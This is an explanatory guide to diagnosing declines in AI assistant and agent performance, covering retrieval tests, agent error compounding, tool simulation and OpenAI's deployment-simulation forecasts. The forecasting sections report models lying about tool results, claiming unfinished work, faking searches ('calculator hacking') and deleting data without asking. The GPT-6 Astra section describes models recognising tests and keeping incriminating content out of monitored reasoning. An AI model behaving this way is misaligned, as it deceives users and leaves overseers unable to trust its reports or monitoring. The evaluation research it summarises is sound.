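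Which data to use for retraining depends on what caused the drop. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard advice, which is to reweight the original training data to match the new mix of inputs if that mix explains most of the drop, and to collect new data if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Feng and colleagues add that some differences come from record-keeping, and it may be better to fix that than the model.

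Seegmiller and Preum found that the advantage of training a language model on newer prompts tended to grow with the time between the training and test prompts. The overlap between training sets, described earlier, may explain part of this. Even so, retraining will probably help a company whose examples are two years old more than one that updated them last month.

Retraining can also damage what already works. *TRACE* (2026) examines how a model's performance on its original inputs changes after it is retrained on shifted ones. This change can be unpredictable, even if every right answer stays the same. The method puts an upper bound on the change, using separate terms for the shift in the data, the difference between the old and new models, and ordinary generalisation error. A large difference between the models suggests unstable fine-tuning. An operator can make a simpler check by running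 March's prompts through the retrained system before release.

Sometimes the best response is to do nothing. If the mix of questions has become harder, but accuracy within each category is steady and the overall error rate is within the tolerance set in advance, the company can leave the system as it is and expect a lower score.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The old system beats the new one on current prompts | Revert the update, or the part of it that a replay identifies as the cause |
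| Both systems do badly on a kind of prompt that has become more common | Retrain with more weight on such prompts, then check the older ones |
| Errors concentrate in prompts with no earlier counterpart | Add these prompts to the tests, supply any missing documents, and collect examples for retraining if errors remain |
| Old answers fail when graded by today's facts, and the current system repeats them | Update the documents and answer keys, and check that the system retrieves the new version |
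| One group of customers accounts for most of the decline | Look for a fault specific to that group before changing the system for everyone |
| The mix has changed, but accuracy within categories is steady and the total error rate is within tolerance | Do nothing, apart from revising the expected score |

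## Diagnose workflows that use documents, tools and many turns

In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of its later inputs. An agent, a model that works through a task step by step by calling tools, also shapes its later inputs, because its commands determine which files and search results it reads next. A change to the system therefore also changes the inputs, and comparing logs from before and after can't separate the effects of the two changes.

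Suppose 1,000 customers contact the phone company each month with the same mix of questions, and everyone who gets a wrong first answer sends one follow-up. An update lowers the assistant's accuracy on first messages from 90% to 70%. Follow-ups rise from 100 to 300, or from 9% of all messages to 23%, which looks like a shift in what customers write. If the assistant gets half of the follow-ups right both before and after the update, its overall accuracy falls from 86.4% to 65.4%. Kitagawa's method, averaged over the two orders, would attribute 4.2 of those 21 points to the changed mix of messages, although the update caused the whole drop.

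The company can avoid this mistake by comparing only first messages, which customers write before the assistant has answered. If first messages are the same in both months but later ones differ, the system is the likelier cause, though a document or an outside service may also have changed. The company can also save conversations up to a chosen message and have each version of the system write only the next answer, so that both versions receive identical inputs. This test misses problems that build up over several turns, so some tests should still run from start to finish.

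### The document substitution test

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. A wrong answer may come from the collection, the search or the model. The company can tell these apart by giving the model the right document:

1. Draw a random sample of wrong answers.
2. For each question, have someone who knows the subject look for a current document that contains the answer, without relying on the assistant's own search.
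3. If there is one, put it in the prompt in place of the retrieved passages and run the question again.
4. Grade the new answers in the same way as the old ones.

Suppose the company tests 100 wrong answers. For 20 of them, no document contains the answer. Another 45 become correct once the model has the right document, and the remaining 35 stay wrong.

The 20 questions without a document show a gap in the collection. Better search can't fill it, so somebody has to write the missing page, and until then the assistant should say it doesn't know. Searching widely is worthwhile before deciding that a document is missing. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) examined 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. Between October 2024 and October 2025, LangChain's main repository lost 67% of its documents. A collection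 of ten related repositories still contained the facts needed to answer all but one question, partly because other projects' documentation had come to cover the same material.

The 45 answers that became correct when the model was given the right document suggest a retrieval problem. The system may have failed to find the document, or found it and then dropped it to keep the prompt within a length limit. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls the second case a "packing failure". The original prompt may also have contained the document among so many others that the model overlooked it. In the same study, retrieving more passages made the prompt more likely to contain the answer, but beyond a moderate number the model's answers got worse. The company can distinguish these cases by reading the saved prompts.

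Some of the 45 answers would have been right anyway, because a model that fails once may succeed on a second try. The company should also rerun the 80 questions with their original passages. If 10 of those answers are now right, the document accounts for only about 35 of the 45 corrections.

The 35 answers that stay wrong suggest a problem with the model or its instructions, but the answer key may be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for sorting errors without rerunning anything. If the retrieved text lacked the necessary facts, the rule attributes the error to retrieval. If the facts were there but the answer didn't follow from them, it attributes the error to the model. If the facts were there and the answer followed from them, a person should check the reference answer and the grader. The rule matched the true cause in 91% of 600 simulated errors,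 which probably have clearer causes than real ones.

The proportions vary between systems. In a sample of 200 errors from one system, *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributed 32.5% to retrieval, 31.0% to the model's use of correct evidence, and 24.5% to a component that decides whether the evidence is sufficient. On one of the four question sets, retrieval caused 47% of the errors.

To explain a decline, the company has to run the test on errors from both months. Suppose 1,000 graded answers from March included 60 errors: 12 with no document, 15 that the right document corrects and 33 that stay wrong even with it. June's 1,000 answers include the 100 errors above. The right document corrects 30 of the 40 additional errors, so the company should look first at what changed in retrieval. The model is responsible for the 35 June errors that stay wrong, but there were almost as many in March.

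### How answers change when the documents change

Adding documents can change many answers while leaving accuracy almost the same. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) kept a DeepSeek model, its prompt and its search settings fixed, and expanded the collection of web pages it searched from one part to seven. The model answered 400 questions twice with each collection. Answers based on different collections disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for answers based on the same collection, so the expansion accounts for about 10 points of disagreement. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

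On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small collection and a different answer both times with the large one. For example, it named Darth Vader's Star Destroyer as the *Devastator* with the small collection and as the *Executor* with the large one. On 35 of the 40, none of the answers matched the reference answer, so the change couldn't affect the score.

On 200 questions from another test, the expansion accounted for only 2 points of disagreement. The experiment also used general web pages, and the model scored slightly higher without search, so a company with a well-chosen collection may see a different effect. Even so, Ning's advice to treat a rebuilt index like a new release is sensible. The company can run the same questions twice through each index, old and new, and read the answers that consistently changed.

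Outdated documents do more obvious harm. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the official answer had changed. In one experiment, they took about 50 questions that each model answered correctly without documents, then added a document with the old answer. A Llama model got 30% of them wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, also changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document.

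By contrast, models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials. They use documents well but are poor at judging whether one still applies. Dates alone helped only a little. The larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 test cases once the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying. A line such as "this page stopped applying on May 12" is therefore more useful than a publication date, and removing the page from the index is safer still.

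These results suggest adding a run without documents to the substitution test. If the model is right with no documents and wrong with the retrieved ones, a retrieved document probably caused the error. This works for public facts, but not for the phone company's own prices, which the model can get only from a document.

### Longer tasks or less reliable steps?

If each step of an agent's task succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error causes the whole task to fail, then a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes about 82% of its 20-step tasks (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

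The success rate can fall to about 60% because tasks have grown from 20 steps to 50 with each step still 99% reliable (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%), or because tasks still take 20 steps but each step is now only 97.5% reliable (0.975²⁰ ≈ 60%). Longer tasks are a change in the inputs. Less reliable steps on the same tasks usually mean the system has changed, though an outside service that has started to return errors would have the same effect.

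| | Tasks grew to 50 steps | Reliability fell to 97.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Errors per 1,000 steps | 10 | 25 |
| Runs with no error in the first 20 steps | 82% | 60% |
| Old system on the new tasks | 60% | 82% |
| New system on the old tasks | 82% | 60% |

The final success rate is the same in both cases, so the operator needs logs that record whether each step succeeded, or at least whether the work was correct at a fixed checkpoint such as step 20. The last two rows require a replay.

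The number of steps in the log is a poor measure of a task's length because it depends on the agent. An agent that has become worse may repeat failed commands and take 50 steps on a job that used to take 20. The operator should use a measure that doesn't depend on the current system, such as the number of files the job requires changing or the number of steps the old system takes on it.

### When steps are not independent

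The formula assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word per turn and asking for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without step-by-step reasoning, kept the total correct for 15 turns less than half the time.

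The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong. Larger models also had this problem, but versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore see errors accumulate late in a task, even if turning it off makes little difference in single-step tests.

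Agents can also do better than pⁿ by noticing and fixing their mistakes, but some runs go wrong altogether. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model lost track of the business in some runs and rarely recovered. The survey calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful null model rather than a confirmed law.

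Differences between tasks can look like changes in reliability within a task. Suppose an agent has 99.9% reliability per step on half its tasks and 97% on the rest. It completes 76% of 20-step tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, a 76% success rate at 20 steps would imply 51% at 50 steps, but the agent achieves 58%. Someone looking only at these averages might conclude that the agent makes fewer errors as a task goes on, although its reliability per step is constant within each task.

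Researchers disagree about how to interpret such averages for real agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent's chance of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a person. Its author, Toby Ord, later concluded that this chance declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates at different task lengths can't show whether it declines, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve as a declining chance of failure.

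Running each task twice helps to separate chance errors from tasks the agent can't do. At a 60% success rate, both runs will succeed on about 36% of tasks if every task has the same chance of success, and on 60% if the agent fails the same tasks every time. Making steps more reliable addresses chance errors, while tasks that always fail may need a tool or document the agent doesn't have.

Zhao also found that a longer task can make its early steps harder. In four experiments with two open-weight models, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps shared by the short and long versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. Longer tasks can therefore lower reliability even when the system hasn't changed, so a fall in the success rate at step 20 doesn't prove that an update is responsible. Running the old system on the new tasks is a better way to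 check whether the update caused the fall.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

A log of a failed run often contains several steps that look wrong, because an early error affects everything after it. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) measured how hard it is to find the original error. They planted a fault in one of an agent's three searches, for example by replacing the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, and let the agent continue. When the fault was in the second or third search, a language model that read the whole log identified the right search less than half the time. A simple rule was right on 91% of the faults in the first search, but it selected the first search in almost every case.

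They also tried repairing the searches one at a time, starting with the first, to see which repair corrected the answer. In one set of 51 failures, the fault was a single false fact in the results of the second search. When they repaired one search and left the rest of the log unchanged, they found the fault 59% of the time. The model that only read the log found it 49% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. When they repaired a search and had the agent redo all the later steps, they found the fault only 14% of the time.

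This probably happens because when the agent restarts after the first search, it also repeats the second one, this time without the planted error. The answer is then correct, so the first search looks like the cause. Working backwards from the last search should avoid this. All of these methods also had the correct answer to compare with, which an operator often lacks, so a confident explanation based on one finished log deserves some suspicion.

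### Replaying tasks when tools have state

A tool has state if its reply depends on earlier events. For example, a billing system returns a different balance after a refund. State makes replay difficult because the new system may make calls that the old one never made, and the log contains no replies to them. Sending those calls to the live billing system could refund a customer twice.

The most reliable solution is to run the agent on a copy of the files and databases as they were at the start of the task. If some tools can't be copied, the operator can return the recorded reply whenever the agent repeats a recorded call, and have a language model make up the other replies. *Firefly* (2026) works this way, and 78.9% of the replies the agent received were exact copies of real ones. If each reply independently had that chance of being real, fewer than one in 100 runs with 20 calls would contain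 only real replies.

Simulated tool replies can also affect grading. When *Gecko* (2026) replaced real tools with simulated ones, the share of successful tasks that a model grader recognised as successful fell from 96.7% to 91.3%. An operator who compares stored runs with real tools to new runs with simulated ones could mistake this difference for a decline in performance.

The largest test of tool simulation comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-5.4. They kept each session up to the user's last message and had the newer GPT-5.5 do the rest. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, with four aids:

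- the original session, so that it could repeat recorded replies and imitate failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then received the real and simulated endings in random order and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

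This result is encouraging, but it shows only that one model could not tell the endings apart. A stronger model, or a program that checks the details, might do better. The researchers also improved the prompts for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds.

A realistic reply can also be false. If a simulated reply shows all 14 tests passing when two would have failed, the agent will stop work too early, though the ending may look ordinary. *EnvSimBench* (2026) therefore checks each simulated reply against the result a program calculates. An operator can similarly simulate some calls whose real replies are known and compare the two.

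The sessions were a favourable sample in some respects, because the researchers used only those for which they had the complete state of the code and simulated only the final turn. The original session is also less useful when the new model takes a different route, which is when an operator most needs an accurate simulation. Success with code is weak evidence that a simulated billing system would be accurate, because the simulator might have to invent the billing records.

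An A/A test is more useful for diagnosis because it shows how much the replay itself changes the results. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports one in which GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions. Rates of misaligned behaviour in the replays roughly matched the real ones, within error bars. The phone company should likewise replay March's tasks through March's system before comparing it with June's. The next section covers how well OpenAI's method forecasts a new model's behaviour.

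### Records to keep

Most of these tests are impossible if the company starts keeping records only after the score has fallen.

| Record | What to save | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Document snapshots | Every version of each document, the dates when it applied, and the search index's settings | Did the collection contain the new refund page on June 3? |
| Tool versions | The code and settings of each tool, and the version of any outside service | Did the weather service switch to Fahrenheit, or did our conversion code break? |
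| Full traces | Everything the model received and produced at each step, including retrieved passages, tool calls, raw replies and error messages | Which step first went wrong, and can we restart the task from there? |
| System-prompt history | The full text of each version, when it went live and which customers received it | Did the decline begin before or after the edit? |

A trace should contain the exact text sent to the model, because the conversation on the customer's screen can look complete when the model's input is not, as with Anthropic's bug that dropped earlier reasoning. The trace should also record the model's name and settings, including any left at the supplier's default. Ning didn't set the temperature and has no record of the default value, so nobody can repeat that experiment exactly.

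The system-prompt history matters even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared rates of misbehaviour from week to week, but couldn't separate the effects of changes in users' conversations from the effects of edits to the system prompt.

Storing documents and prompts takes little space, since the company can save each version once and put only its number in the trace. Full traces take more space and may contain customers' personal details. The company could keep full traces for a random sample of tasks, with a fixed deletion date, and save only step counts, outcomes and version numbers for the rest. The sample should include successful tasks as well as failures, so the company can tell whether an odd-looking step causes failures or is routine.

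## Forecast behaviour on real traffic before release

A company that keeps its old conversations can also use them to test a new version of its assistant before customers see it. OpenAI has done this on a large scale to estimate how often its models will misbehave after release.

### Test prompts differ from real traffic

Developers usually test a new model on prompts they wrote themselves or chose for their difficulty, so distribution shift between testing and real use begins on the first day of deployment.

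OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" show how large this gap can be. They are real user prompts, but OpenAI selected ones that had led earlier models to respond badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has the same warning. Williams and colleagues give both rates for GPT-5.4:

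| Type of disallowed response | Rate on Challenging Prompts | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% |

The test rate is about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and over 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor converts test rates into real ones. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding severe failures that are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations.

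### How deployment simulation works

The method that Williams and colleagues published in June 2026, deployment simulation, replaces test prompts with recent conversations:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Cut each conversation just after the chosen message and keep everything before it.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
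5. Have a grader check each response for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
6. Freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions.
7. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the rates with the forecasts.

For example, if the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated responses for harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

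In the main test, the researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content. The other nine included lying about tool results and claiming to have finished work the model had not done. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the responses. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models' real rates were known. In total, they used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

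The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release. Both sets were blind, because the researchers did not look at the real rates until April 21.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across the three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0% on the prompts, so the test could not predict any change. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts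 in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the Challenging Prompts nine times, which is close to guessing.

Before a release, nobody knows which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so a developer can't use the 12 out of 13 result to judge how far to trust a new forecast. Sorting the cases by the size of the predicted change is more useful. By the paper's rounded figures, simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them.

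Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that GPT-5.2's rates would not change, and both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

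| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(Rates are per 100,000 responses.)

Williams and colleagues had predicted in their registration that simulation would beat the assumption of no change, and it didn't. Their measure was the negative log-likelihood,

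−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))

where p is the forecast rate and the grader flags K of N real responses. A lower value means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. Simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

This measure gives much more weight to common behaviours than to rare ones. The penalty for forecasting half the real rate is about 100 times as large for a behaviour that occurs 200 times in 100,000 responses as for one that occurs twice. Three behaviours therefore largely determined the result. The simulation did much worse than the no-change forecast on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools.

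Simulation came closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor for all 11. For the nine behaviours whose rates changed less, simulation came closer for only three.

A developer could use the old rate as its forecast unless the simulation predicts a large change. That rule would need testing on new releases, and it would have failed for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted a rate far below the old rate but the real rate was three times higher than the old rate.

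### Changed conversations or an unrealistic simulation?

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times the forecast, the largest forecast error for that model.

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations change after the release, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then ran the simulation again with GPT-5.4's own conversations. The error is the product of two factors:

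real rate / forecast = (second simulation / forecast) × (real rate / second simulation)

The first factor measures the effect of changed conversations, since the model and the simulation software are the same. The second is an A/A test of the simulation, because GPT-5.4 is answering GPT-5.4's own conversations. Suppose the forecast is 10, the second simulation gives 12 and the real rate is 36. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3.6, which is 1.2 from changed conversations multiplied by 3 from the simulation. The factors can also cancel out. If the second simulation gives 20 and the real rate is 10, the forecast of 10 is correct only because the factors are 2 and 0.5.

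Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had matched the real service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it. Producing realistic tool replies, discussed in the previous section, is a harder problem.

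This is encouraging for the method, because a developer can improve its own software but can't control what users ask. However, the 2.5 comes from a single release, and a release that changed how people use ChatGPT could produce a larger error. Besides users' behaviour, the first factor also includes the effect of changing the model that wrote the earlier answers in each conversation, from GPT-5.2 in the forecast to GPT-5.4 in the second simulation.

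Rates of misbehaviour also changed while the same model was in use. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. This comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little time. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of the variation. Chance probably explains some too, because the study had about 200,000 conversations from seven weeks of GPT-5.2, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only about three times a week.

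Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, which reduces the influence of any one unusual week. They now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it when they later applied the search to simulated GPT-5.1 responses. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that none occurred more than about three times in 100,000 responses, assuming that the search detects anything that appears at least ten times.

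### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with the public WildChat dataset. Its conversations are two to three years older, so this also tests how well the method works when inputs shift a lot. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final response to 100,000 of the conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In comparisons of two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less in a given way 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

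*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also covers two older models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat simulation at about its real rate, although the conversations are older than the behaviour, so prompts can expose a fault that emerged after they were written.

Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in others. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times they report for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few extreme errors or a different way of averaging may explain the discrepancy. A large gap is still plausible, because two thirds of the sampled conversations have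 at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can often detect concealment only by comparing the answer with the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their responses misaligned. The order closely matched a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models in both rankings. GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

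### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects that a prompt is a test. Suppose a model lies in 1% of its answers when it doesn't suspect a test, but in only 0.1% when it does. If it suspects a test on 99% of test prompts and 5% of real ones, the test will measure a rate of about 0.11%, while the rate on real traffic is about 0.96%. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would not correct this error.

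Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conversations from conventional evaluations, which included coding tasks, a mathematics competition and scenarios designed to elicit scheming, the figure was 99–100%. GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it misclassified as tests were largely homework or people trying out the model.

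These figures work like a classifier two-sample test. The share that GPT-5.2 classed as tests differs by at least 93 percentage points between real conversations and conventional evaluations, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.93. Between real and simulated conversations, the share differs by only 0.3 points. This doesn't prove that those two are alike, because GPT-5.2 was used to detect tests, not simulated responses, and everything before the final response in the simulated conversations was originally real.

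The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it, which they call "metagaming". The rate was 0.12% in real use and 0.08% in the simulation, but between 0.8% and 76% in conventional evaluations.

### The simulation of GPT-6 Astra

Results from a newer model are less reassuring. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI simulated how it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol would handle 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

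However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor also judges misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Either effect could reduce the number of flags without making the model safer, so the drop from 73 to 34 is weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks.

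OpenAI considers a direct comparison more informative because the original sessions came from a mix of models. A judge like the one in the previous section mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Metagaming was also almost equally common in simulated and real use.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found frequent evaluation awareness in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, a news site, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. The problem may be growing, as *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report on the next version, released in November, describes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The close match between real and simulated conversations for GPT-5.2 may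 therefore not hold for newer models.

### Limits of the forecasts

The main study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It leaves out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, companies that use the models through the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. So a phone company that runs its assistant through the API would need to make forecasts from its own conversations.

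Old conversations also can't show how a model will use a feature that didn't exist when they took place. If the phone company plans to let its assistant issue refunds, none of its stored conversations will contain a refund made by the assistant. The company would have to write test cases for refunds, and could then release the feature to a few customers before the rest.

Detecting rare failures takes very large samples. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If the phone company replayed 1,000 conversations, it would have a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one response in 1,000. For a small operator, the method is therefore better suited to forecasting ordinary accuracy than rare harms.

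Grading errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a grader catches every real case of some behaviour but also wrongly flags 5 in every 100,000 responses. If the true rate triples from 2 to 6 per 100,000, the measured rate rises from 7 to 11, an increase of only about 1.6 times. The false flags appear in both the forecast and the later check, so the forecast can look accurate even when the measured rate is mostly false flags.

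OpenAI also developed the method, chose the categories, supplied the grader and holds the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main test. Williams and colleagues did register their hypotheses and report that the method failed to beat the no-change forecast. They also disclosed that they had originally entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a mistake that had favoured their method. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the success rates of 92% and 54% for predicting the direction of large changes, but not the failure against the no-change forecast. An independent evaluator with access to the logs could provide stronger evidence by registering forecasts before the next release and checking them afterwards.
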